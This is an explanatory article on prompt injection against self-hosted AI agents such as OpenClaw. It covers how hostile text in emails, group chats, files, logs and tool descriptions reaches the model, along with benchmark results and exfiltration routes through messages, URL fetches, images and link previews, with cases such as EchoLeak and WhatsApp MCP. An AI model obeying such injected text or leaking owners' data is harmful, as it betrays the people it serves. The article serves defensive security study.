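# Prompt injection in self-hosted AI agents: connected channels and file access as inputs and outputs

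## What is a self-hosted agent, and what is prompt injection?

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that runs on a machine its owner controls and uses a language model to act with the owner's accounts and files. The owner might message it from a phone and ask it to find a booking in their email, rename a folder of scans or tell a colleague that a meeting has moved. Prompt injection is an attack on these agents and on most other software built around language models. Someone with no authority over the agent writes text that reaches the model, and the model treats it as an instruction. The best-known self-hosted agent is OpenClaw, a free and open-source program that appeared in late 2025, and security researchers often use it as their test case.

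### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model reads text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a file or send a message, and it carries nothing over from one request to the next. It works only from what it learned in training and from its context, which is all the text it reads before producing its next step. In an agent, the context typically holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any material gathered during the task. Software has to assemble this context each time the model runs. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* ranks that assembly above every other engineering decision in an agent. This seems about right for security, since anyone who can get text into the context has a chance to influence the output.

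To act, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its parameters, such as a word to search for in the mailbox or the path of a file to read. A surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. According to GoDaddy's *How does OpenClaw work*, this repeats until the model produces a final reply instead of another call. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects the loop to ReAct, an established research pattern in which a model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation of the action's result.

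Suppose the owner asks whether the plumber has confirmed for Thursday. The context holds the standing instructions and the question. The model outputs a call to search the mailbox, and the runtime appends a list of three messages. The model then outputs a call to open the newest one, and the runtime appends its full text. On the third pass, the model answers that the plumber is confirmed for nine. By then the context contains a paragraph the plumber wrote, although nobody decided to let the plumber address the agent. Reading an email adds its text to the context, and so does reading a web page, a PDF or the output of a command.

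The third pass could also have produced another tool call, and the runtime would have carried that out too. According to the *Agent loop* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the runtime validates the arguments of each call against the tool's schema, a formal description of the input the tool accepts. This check will catch a malformed date, but it can't determine whether the owner's question or the plumber's email prompted the call.

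### OpenClaw as the running example

OpenClaw's gateway is a background process that runs continuously. It holds the connections to chat services, receives incoming messages, assigns them to a session (a stored conversation) and sends the replies back. Jin and colleagues list WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat among the services it supports. Each of these is a channel, a connection through which text reaches or leaves the agent. Mailboxes, web tools and shared folders are also channels in this sense.

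According to OpenClaw's own comparison with a rival program, it handles email as automation, unlike chat. An incoming email starts an isolated session under a reader agent, which can use whatever tools the owner has allowed it, and separate add-ons handle sending. The isolation keeps a stranger's email out of the owner's main conversation, but does not by itself remove any tools.

OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists reading, writing and editing files as core tools, along with one that runs shell commands, the typed commands that control an operating system. These tools are available unless the owner's tool policy removes them. Others search the web, fetch pages and operate a browser, which may already be logged in to the owner's accounts. With the shell alone, the agent can do most of what a person could do at the keyboard, so it can do more than the list of named tools suggests.

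Each agent also has a workspace, a folder of plain text files that the owner can edit. One file gives operating instructions, another describes a persona and its boundaries, a third profiles the owner, and an optional fourth holds long-term memory. On the first turn of a new session, OpenClaw copies their contents into the system prompt, the standing instructions in the context. The agent can rewrite these files as it works, so if injected text gets into one of them, OpenClaw can copy that text into the system prompt of later sessions.

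Skills also extend the program. Each skill is a folder containing written instructions for a task, and often scripts. OpenClaw loads skills from its installation, the owner's personal folders and the workspace. If two skills share a name, it uses the workspace version. Third parties distribute skills through a public repository called ClawHub, so an owner who installs one adds another person's instructions, and sometimes their code, to the agent.

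The loop can also start without a message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a job named "Proactive check", called the heartbeat in earlier versions, that the initial setup creates. It runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval, waits until the agent is idle, and works inside the agent's main conversation. New text can also enter partway through a task, because OpenClaw by default feeds a chat message that arrives during a run into that run.

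The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it had become Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic complained about the trademark. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later, because he found Moltbot awkward to say. The program spread quickly in those weeks, when Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, was drawing a lot of attention. By 2 March about 247,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred the project. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenClaw the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026 and puts installations above 220,000, a figure taken from the trade press. In March the Chinese government moved to restrict its use at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing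 security.

Steinberger announced in February 2026 that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Donations fund the foundation, which sells no paid tier or hosted service. It released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports changes to installation, memory, skills, automations and security features, among other things. Later releases include OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), which added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

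OpenClaw's main competitor is Hermes Agent, an open-source program that the New York lab Nous Research launched in February 2026. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that within a few months Hermes had passed OpenClaw on a leaderboard of the tokens (small units of text) that agents consume each day, compiled by the model platform OpenRouter. The ranking reflects text processed on one platform, so it is a poor guide to the number of users. Nous Research's developer documentation describes an agent loop and a messaging gateway much like OpenClaw's. The two programs differ in some details relevant to prompt injection, such as how they handle email. Hermes checks that the sender is known, then carries on a conversation by email with its configured core tools switched on. A smaller alternative called NanoClaw runs its agents inside containers, which limit what a program can reach on the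 host machine.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The attack is older than these programs. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported it to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name independently in September 2022, and his blog posts popularized it.

The typical target at that time was a simple application with a fixed instruction written by the developer, such as to translate whatever followed into French. The application pasted the user's text after the instruction and sent both to the model as one piece. If the user's text contained its own instruction, the model might follow that instead of translating. This is direct prompt injection, where the attacker types to the model. The victim was usually the developer, who often suffered nothing worse than embarrassment.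 In February 2023, a Stanford student used this method to make Microsoft's Bing Chat reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney.

Also in February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors published *Not what you've signed up for*, the first systematic study of indirect prompt injection, which is prompt injection placed in content that an agent reads while doing a task. The attacker leaves text somewhere an application will later fetch it, such as a web page, and another person's ordinary request brings it into the model's context. That person has typed nothing wrong and may never see the injected text. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on several systems, including ones built on GPT-4. Attempting one takes little skill. Some job applicants have put white text on the white background of a résumé, invisible to a recruiter, in the hope that a screening model would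 rate them more highly.

The distinction between direct and indirect injection is less clear with a self-hosted agent. A stranger who finds the agent on Telegram and sends it a request is typing to it directly, which is direct injection by the older definition. Jin and colleagues nonetheless list injection through channel messages as indirect, alongside poisoned web pages and documents. The label matters little, because in either case the text comes from someone who lacks the owner's authority, and it sits in the same context as the owner's own words.

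People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, but they are different problems. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and looks for wording that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. An attacker can combine the two but often doesn't need to, because forwarding a document or changing a calendar entry is the sort of work that owners want done. Such an action is wrong because of who asked for it, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no obvious reason to refuse.

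### What self-hosting changes

Self-hosting refers to the agent's loop, tools and stored files. The language model usually runs elsewhere. OpenClaw, for example, sends the assembled context to a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI and gets the next step back. Some owners run a model on their own hardware, which keeps the context away from the provider, but the model still reads hostile emails, so prompt injection remains possible.

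The larger change is in what an attacker can gain. A program running under someone's user account can ordinarily open whatever that account can open, and so can an agent installed this way. Wang and colleagues describe OpenClaw as having full access to the local system, with links to services such as Gmail and the payment processor Stripe. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, given access to a channel, send messages to anyone. On the default settings for a single owner, it runs shell commands without asking for approval. Sandboxing, which would confine the commands to an isolated environment, is off by default.

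The owner chooses settings like these, and so becomes a kind of system administrator, willing or not. OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as conservative, and for access they mostly are. On a regular installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Group chats must be on an allowlist, which blocks anything not listed. But the same page notes that, by default, an agent with the messaging tool can send messages to other conversations and other chat services. The agent can also run shell commands without asking for approval, so the defaults restrict who can talk to the agent more tightly than what it can do.

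The project defends that balance as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. Its documentation treats each gateway as one trust boundary, for one person or for a team whose members trust each other, and warns that everyone who can message an agent shares the authority of its tools. It also tells owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance. Under the project's rules, a successful prompt injection is not a vulnerability unless it bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox, and the maintainers close reports that show only the injection without action. This is understandable, since they do not control the models, but it leaves the remaining risk with the person who installed the software. One maintainer warned on Discord that the project is far too dangerous for anyone who cannot run a command line. Version 2.0 has since made it easier for such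 people to install.

Running the software at home also gives only limited protection from strangers. A gateway closed to the internet blocks incoming connections, but the agent still fetches text from outside. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* notes that even when only the owner can message the agent, search results, web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can carry hostile instructions. It concludes that "the content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender." Someone blocked by the pairing code on Telegram can still email the owner or comment on a shared document. If the half-hourly check includes the inbox, the agent may read that email while the owner is asleep.

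## How does text in a message, file or web page become an instruction?

A stranger's email in the owner's inbox has no effect on the agent until the agent opens it. Its effect then depends largely on how ordinary software assembles the model's context.

### One email, from inbox to tool call

The owner asks the agent on Telegram to go through the latest emails and answer anything simple. According to *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), OpenClaw converts such a message to a standard format, checks its source and sender against the access rules, and passes it to the right session, where another layer builds the prompt and calls the model. The identity checks apply to the Telegram message, which did come from the owner.

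The model responds with a call to fetch recent mail. The runtime runs the mail tool and gets back five messages, including the stranger's. According to its documentation, OpenClaw puts boundary markers around external content, labels the source as external and usually adds a security notice. The runtime then adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again.

At this point the conversation is a list of messages containing the standing instructions, the owner's request, the model's call and the tool's result, each labelled with its role. Because the model can't read a list, software joins the messages into one string, with special markers where each begins and ends, and splits the string into tokens. The stranger's sentence is now a run of tokens in the same sequence as the owner's request, some way after it.

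In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) write this step as a function Γ that turns the context C into one token sequence, x = Γ(C). C contains the trusted system rules, the user's request, the agent's own history and whatever the agent has observed from outside. The model chooses its next action from x alone, so if Γ leaves out who wrote a passage, the model has no other way to find out.

The model uses its input to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the input and repeats the process. If the resulting tokens form a valid call to forward a file, the runtime carries it out like any other call. No separate component sorts the input into instructions and information, so a stranger's sentence in a message, file or web page becomes an instruction only in the sense that its presence makes such a call more likely.

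### Message roles

Role labels are the main way to tell the model whose words it is reading. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds requests from the person the agent serves, the assistant role holds the model's own earlier output, and the tool role holds whatever a tool returned. Developers train models to give system text priority over user text, and to use tool output as information rather than follow it as instructions. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy.

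Software adds role markers according to strict rules, but the markers are just more tokens in the sequence, and they affect the model's output only as far as training taught the model to respond to them. This makes them different from the computer permissions they resemble, because an operating system checks a permission before it opens a file, however the request is worded.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak that habit can be. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify, from a model's internal activations, which marker surrounded a given token. Because the passages were the same under every marker, the probe could learn only the marker's effect. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers, which is roughly what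 happens when a stranger phrases an email as a request. If the markers determined how the model represented the text, the probe should have classified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four open models, it gave a 76–88% probability that the text was the user's, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

To test whether the probe's readings predicted behaviour, the researchers also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page. The injected command stayed the same, and only the text around it varied. The success rate rose from 2% when the probe rated the command least like the user's words to 70% when it rated it most like them. In another set of attacks, which imitated the model's own reasoning, rewording the text to remove the imitation but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The link between a text's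 style and whether the model obeys it is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger commercial models. Ye and colleagues found in a smaller test that plain injected commands in a web page succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one model. They attribute this resistance to models having memorised what attacks look like, rather than tracking where text came from. If they are right, models should be least resistant to attacks with unfamiliar wording.

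### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older security problem, SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting in what a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL, the language of database commands, can change what the command does. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database never interprets that text as SQL.

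*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection. Parameterised queries work by enforcing a difference that already exists in how a database handles commands and data. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions from certain places, or highlight which parts are data, but these methods add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be.

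Unlike a database, which can store a visitor's surname without understanding it, an agent has to interpret an email to be useful, and some of what it reads should change what it does. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved to four o'clock, the agent's owner probably wants the calendar updated. Even a clean separation of data from commands would therefore not settle which data may influence which actions.

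Ordinary input sanitising can fix one part of the problem. If a stranger could type the exact characters that open a new turn, and software took them for a real marker, the stranger could forge a message from the owner. For common families of self-hosted models, OpenClaw strips these characters from external content before the model sees it, and hosted providers do their own cleaning. This is well worth doing, but the role-confusion results suggest that an attacker can often succeed without the marker, because the model can mistake text that sounds like the user for the user's own.

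David C prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and should not use a language model if the result would be intolerable. Although he is pessimistic about the model itself, he still recommends using ordinary code to limit what the whole system can do.

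### Who can write to each input

OpenClaw has separate controls for who can trigger the agent and for what text the model receives once it is triggered. An operator who tightens the first may wrongly assume that this also tightens the second.

Direct messages come from the owner and anyone the owner has approved, and all of them enter as user requests. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced OpenClaw's code and found that the program checks whether the sender is the owner, but only to withhold certain owner-only tools from other senders. The model gets the message text with no stable identifier for the sender. The maintainers closed an issue about this and marked it "not planned". That fits their assumption of a single trusted operator, but it means the model can't reliably tell an approved friend's request from the owner's.

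Sender approval can fail. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 35 security advisories for the adapters that connect OpenClaw to chat services, across 15 platforms. In 13, an allowlist relied on an identity field that the sender could change. Ten involve adapters that failed to verify that an incoming request was genuine, and 12 involve adapters that leaked credentials or let injected content through. OpenClaw has tightened some of its allowlist matching. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Groups* listed Telegram usernames as valid allowlist entries, but the newer edition lists only numeric user IDs, because usernames no longer match when the program runs.

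Group chats can include people the owner didn't choose. Under the documented defaults, a group message triggers the agent only if the allowlist covers it and it mentions the agent. But OpenClaw by default keeps quoted messages and recent history as received, whoever wrote them, and its *Ambient room events* page gives a default history limit of 50. A member who cannot trigger the agent can therefore post text that the model reads when an approved member next mentions the agent. The contextVisibility setting can restrict this extra text to approved senders. Jin and colleagues describe another route, in which the owner asks for a summary of recent Slack conversations and a post in a public channel contains an instruction in invisible characters.

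Contact details, though short, are also text that can reach the model. People generally choose their own display names, and someone other than the owner may have named the group. OpenClaw records a group's title and members, if known, with each incoming message. The earlier documentation also describes an option, off by default, that fills in missing names from a Mac's contacts database. The newer version presents group names and participant labels to the model as untrusted metadata, inside a fence that separates them from system instructions. Researchers have reported attacks through contacts and email, which a later section covers.

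Anyone who knows or guesses the address can write to the mailbox. Mail reaches the model either as a tool result, as in the example above, or through an automation that starts a session when a message arrives. OpenClaw's documentation tells owners to treat mail that arrives through an automation as untrusted even when it comes from a system they control, because their own mail system also delivers messages from strangers. OpenClaw also extracts text from attached documents and wraps it in the same external-content markers. The Cloud Security Alliance rates injection through uploaded files as a high risk because instructions can sit in an image's metadata or a document's structure, where a person opening the file is unlikely to notice them.

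Anyone with edit permission can add text to a shared folder, and a downloads folder contains text written by whoever created the downloaded files. The agent reads these files with the same tool it uses for the owner's notes, and their contents come back as tool results. Web pages also arrive as tool results when the agent searches, fetches an address or opens a browser. Their text comes from the publisher and, on many sites, from anyone who leaves a comment. An attacker who uses a web page has to wait for the agent to visit it, so it is harder to target a particular owner this way than by email.

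The maintainers of a code repository, and anyone whose contributions they accept, can change its contents. Its documentation reaches the model like any other page. But if the agent installs a package from the repository or imports it into a program, the code runs with the agent's permissions, and the model may never read the harmful part. This is more a supply-chain attack than a prompt injection, although injected text might persuade the agent to install the package.

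Log files are a less obvious way for outside text to reach an agent. When the security company Eye Security was setting up OpenClaw and asked it to debug its own configuration, the agent read its log files. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) explains that when a connection to the gateway closed early, OpenClaw copied two descriptive fields from the connecting program into its log without sanitizing them. Without logging in, the program could add almost 14,800 characters, or several pages of text, that the agent might later read.

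The attack required a reachable gateway, which a default installation doesn't have, although Eye Security cites internet-scanning data showing more than 10,000 OpenClaw installations exposed online. The owner also had to ask the agent for help with a problem, so that it would read the logs. Even then, the attack did not reliably work. In Eye Security's own test, the agent noticed the planted text and warned of a possible injection. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), an entry in its vulnerability database, rates the flaw low, at 3.1 out of 10, and lists version 2026.2.13 as the fix. The rating seems fair for this bug, but many other programs also log what strangers send.

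### What LivePI measured

LivePI, a benchmark from the University of Pennsylvania published in May 2026, compares how well seven inputs work for an attacker on one real installation. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw version 2026.3.24 on a rented virtual machine with a live browser, a Gmail account, and test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. They filled a folder with invented personal files and gave the agent a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The agent could run shell commands and send email.

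Each case combines an input, a type of attack and one of five goals: emailing details of wallet files, switching off the firewall and automatic updates, running a downloaded script, forwarding a summary of the inbox, or transferring cryptocurrency. The attack types include impersonating a trusted service, inventing an earlier approval, adding an item to an ordinary checklist, and disguising the instruction as a policy change or a skill. In the group chats, the attacker simply mentioned the agent and made the request.

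The benchmark has 169 of 420 possible cases because some combinations didn't make sense. The three chat services each have one attack type and five goals, which gives 15 cases. Email, a local document and a Gist (a short text published on GitHub, here a programming tutorial) each have ten attack types and five goals, which gives 150. The last four cases use a code repository that contains the harmful program itself. An attack counted as a success only if the injected content affected the agent's actions and the attacker's goal was met.

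The table gives attack success rates for the five models, ordered from lowest to highest overall rate. The last row excludes group chat and is calculated from the published rates and case counts.

| Input (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
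| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository link (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gist (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chat (154) | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

Overall failure rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, but the models differed more outside group chat. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 15 of them through group chat. Excluding group chat, it failed in 3 of 154 cases (1.9%), compared with 35 of 154 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of those three failures involved the repository, so Claude Opus 4.6 failed only once in the 150 cases that placed hostile text in an email, a file or a web page. Choosing a stronger model made a large difference on those inputs but did not reduce failures in group chat.

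The local document row has the most uneven results. In these cases, the owner asked the agent to complete the items in a to-do file in order, so following instructions from the file was partly the job, and the model had to identify the item that didn't belong. That might explain GLM-5's 50%, although GLM-5 never followed the injected instructions in the Gist, whose steps the owner had also asked the agent to follow. Perhaps models treat a file on the owner's disk as more trustworthy than a page from the internet, but LivePI did not test that explanation.

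The four repository cases show that a serious failure is possible but give almost no idea of how often it would happen. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, although the same model can respond differently to the same input. The 50 Gist cases reuse ten templates, so they are not really independent, and even if they were, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The researchers picked those ten templates from a catalogue of 77 during pilot runs. They also used GPT-5.3 to judge the results, which could bias them for or against its close relative GPT-5.3-Codex, though they checked concrete effects such as sent emails and changed settings where they could.

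### Why group chat failed every time

The 100% result for five quite different models suggests a shared cause. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it added group members' messages to the conversation with the user role, the same role it gave the owner's messages. It added email, files and fetched pages with the tool-result role. The attacker's account had never paired with the agent and could not message it outside the group, but its requests in the group reached the model in much the same form as the owner's.

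The explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the researchers did not rerun the attacks with the role changed. The group chat attack was also a plain, undisguised request, a type they used on no other input. The settings they tested allowed anyone in the group to make requests of the agent, so the mistake was in those permissions, and a model that obeyed had not misread anything it could see.

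SudoBench comes closer to isolating the effect of a label. Siu and colleagues built 135 pairs of scenarios. Within each pair, the request and any document stay the same, and one piece of information from the runtime changes, such as whether the runtime has verified the document's author. The model should act in one scenario and refuse in the other. When the runtime did not pass this information on, as in OpenClaw, the models received the same input in both scenarios, and ten models got both right in 5.8% of pairs on average. This rose to 49% when the models were given a verified source for each tool result, a list of what the user may do, and an explanation of both in the system prompt. The share of unauthorised requests they refused rose from 40% to 86%.

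Better labels help some models more than others. On the pairs that depended on a document's author, adding the source label alone raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 64 percentage points but did not change Grok 4.20's. Even with both kinds of information, the models failed to complete 37% of the requests they should have carried out.

Later versions of OpenClaw made small changes to group chat. In the newer documentation, a message that mentions the agent is still a user request. If the owner has set the agent to listen to everything in a group, messages that don't mention it are also user requests by default. On Discord, Slack and Telegram, the owner can now have messages without a mention enter as "room events", meaning quiet background, but mentions and direct messages remain user requests. The attack in LivePI used a mention, so this option would not have stopped it.

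Sources disagree about the default setting for who can trigger the agent in a group. LivePI's paper gives it as "open", which lets any member trigger the agent with a mention. OpenClaw's *Groups* (2026) gave the same default on 10 January 2026, when the program was still called Clawdbot, but gave "allowlist" two days later and in later editions. Zhao and colleagues tested a version released more than two months after that change. Neither source explains the mismatch. The documentation may have described the new default before the code adopted it, or something in the setup may have opened the groups.

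Under the currently documented default, a stranger who joined a group could not have triggered the agent as LivePI's attacker did. The owner can still choose the open setting, and OpenClaw's sample configuration for quiet listening in a Telegram group uses it. If the owner runs OpenClaw's security audit command with the option to apply fixes, it can find common open group policies and switch them back to allowlists.

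## How can the agent's outputs carry private data away?

An injected instruction to collect private data is useless to an attacker unless some of that data gets out. Exfiltration requires only an action whose content or destination an outsider can observe, and many of an agent's ordinary actions qualify. Microsoft (2025) gives an extreme case in an account of how it defends its own products. An attacker who can tell whether the agent used a particular tool can learn the answer to one yes-or-no question about the owner's data.

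An agent's outputs can carry private data away in four ways. The agent can send messages, make requests that look like reading, write a reply containing an address that another program fetches automatically, or save data in storage that other people can open. Only the first looks like sending, so an owner reviewing the agent's permissions could easily miss the others.

### Messages, emails and posts

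The agent can leak private data through any tool made for sending. It can write to the attacker directly or post the data somewhere public for the attacker to find. The data can also come from the same connection that sends it out, as the security company Invariant Labs showed with WhatsApp in April 2025.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and a connector that let the agent list WhatsApp chats and send messages. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to agents. In the first experiment, the user had also installed a connector controlled by the attacker. An agent reads the description of every tool it has, so the attacker put the injection in a tool description, and the attack worked without the tool being run. The next time the agent sent a WhatsApp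 message, it used the attacker's number and included the chat history it had already read. The malicious connector displayed a harmless description at installation and replaced it on its second launch. The programs that host these connectors did not tell users when a description changed.

In the second experiment, the attacker needed no malicious connector and instead sent the victim a WhatsApp message. The agent read the message while listing recent chats, then leaked the victim's contacts. The researchers found this version somewhat harder to carry out. They suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's output than to its description, which would fit the ranking of roles that developers train models to follow.

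Cursor asked the user to approve the outgoing message, but the approval window showed only a raw phone number and the harmless beginning of the text. The user would have had to scroll right to see the stolen data. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because it protects messages in transit and the agent was reading them at one end.

Invariant Labs reports no fix by any vendor. It advised users to be careful about connecting agents to untrusted MCP servers, which is sensible but doesn't help in the second experiment, where the only connector was the trusted one. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a different flaw in a WhatsApp connector, which was fixed in version 0.2.1. The connector's local interface accepted requests without authentication, so an attacker could send messages and steal files. Authentication wouldn't stop a prompt injection,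 because the agent is supposed to have access.

### Requests that look like reading

An agent can leak private data through the address of a web page it fetches. To fetch a page, a program sends the address to the server, and that address can include other data. A search form, for example, often adds the search terms to it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses people request. If injected text gets the agent to put a private detail into an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read the detail in the log, even if the page that comes back is blank. A web-fetching tool can therefore send out private data even though it changes nothing and its owner might call it read-only.

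The browser maker Brave demonstrated this in October 2025 on Fellou, a browser with a built-in agent. As Willison recounts, Brave's researchers told Fellou only to open a page. Text on that page led it to open the user's Gmail, read the subject of a recent email and load an outside address containing that subject. An OpenClaw agent whose browser is logged in to the owner's accounts has the same combination of access.

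The owner may also have no record of the request. *ShadowLeak* was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an email with hidden instructions got the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data, and the researchers reported success in every repeated test. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network could miss it. Self-hosting has a small advantage because, when the agent's fetching tool runs on the owner's machine, the request leaves from there and a firewall can at least record it.

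OpenAI now restricts which addresses its agents load automatically. Before an agent loads an address, OpenAI checks whether that exact address is in an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. An address that is already public is unlikely to contain the user's private data. If there is no match, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the warning shows what information would go to the third party.

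The check makes leaks much smaller but can't eliminate them, because the choice between known addresses also carries information. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, has described this since 2023. His post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a site with 36 indexed pages could assign one to each letter and digit, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the problem. A request that selects one of N pages discloses at most log₂ N bits, which is about 5.2 bits for 36 pages and 12 bits for 4,096. A six-digit login code, which holds about 20 bits, would take six requests at one character each, or two with 4,096 pages. Copying a long document this way would be slow, but a name or a code would take few requests. Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from loading the same address twice in a session, which would make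 repeated characters harder to send.

Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, used a version of this against Claude. Claude could fetch only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. The third permission let a hostile site lead Claude through a series of links whose order spelled out details from Claude's memory of past conversations. Paul recovered the user's name, employer and home town. According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid no bounty. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it fetched. This blocks the attack but makes the tool less useful, since most people read the web by following links.

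### Images and EchoLeak

The program that displays an agent's reply can leak data even if the agent makes no request itself. If the reply includes an image, the program fetches it from whatever address the agent wrote. If that address is on the attacker's server and contains private data, the data leaks as soon as the reply appears. An ordinary link to the same address leaks the data if the user clicks it. Rehberger reported image leaks in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in early 2023. Microsoft blocked them in Bing Chat that May, and OpenAI added its first protections in December.

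The best-known case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, Copilot retrieved that email along with confidential material, and its answer included an image address containing the most sensitive details. The employee's browser then tried to load the image.

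Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions, but it missed the email. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed the one in this answer. The browser had a list of permitted image sources, which blocked the attacker's server. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser requested the image through that service, which passed the request, with the data, to the attacker.

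According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the working attack was developed and privately reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. A hosted service can protect every customer at once, whereas a comparable bug in self-hosted software stays open on each machine until its owner installs the update.

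Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability of its kind in a major AI application, although Rehberger also describes the 2023 ChatGPT attack as zero-click. Ravia argues that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at the hostile content or allowed only very limited data to escape. In EchoLeak, the user asked a normal work question, and Copilot found the attacker's email by itself. A self-hosted agent that checks the inbox every half hour can find such an email without the user asking anything.

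Companies differ on whether leaking data through images is a flaw. The security firm Checkmarx found a similar leak in Copilot Chat and reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing it because Microsoft didn't consider it a vulnerability. Google's Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, which removes this route without relying on the model.

### Link previews in chat apps

Link previews in chat apps work much like image loading. When a message contains a link, the app fetches the page to show its title and a thumbnail. In early 2026 the security company PromptArmor reported that these previews exposed people who used OpenClaw through Telegram.

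An owner might ask the agent, on Telegram, to summarise a web page that contains an injection. The injection gets the agent to include a link to the attacker's server in its summary, with private data in the address. Telegram requests that address to build a preview, and the attacker's server logs the request. Even if the owner notices the odd link, the attacker already has the data. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click.

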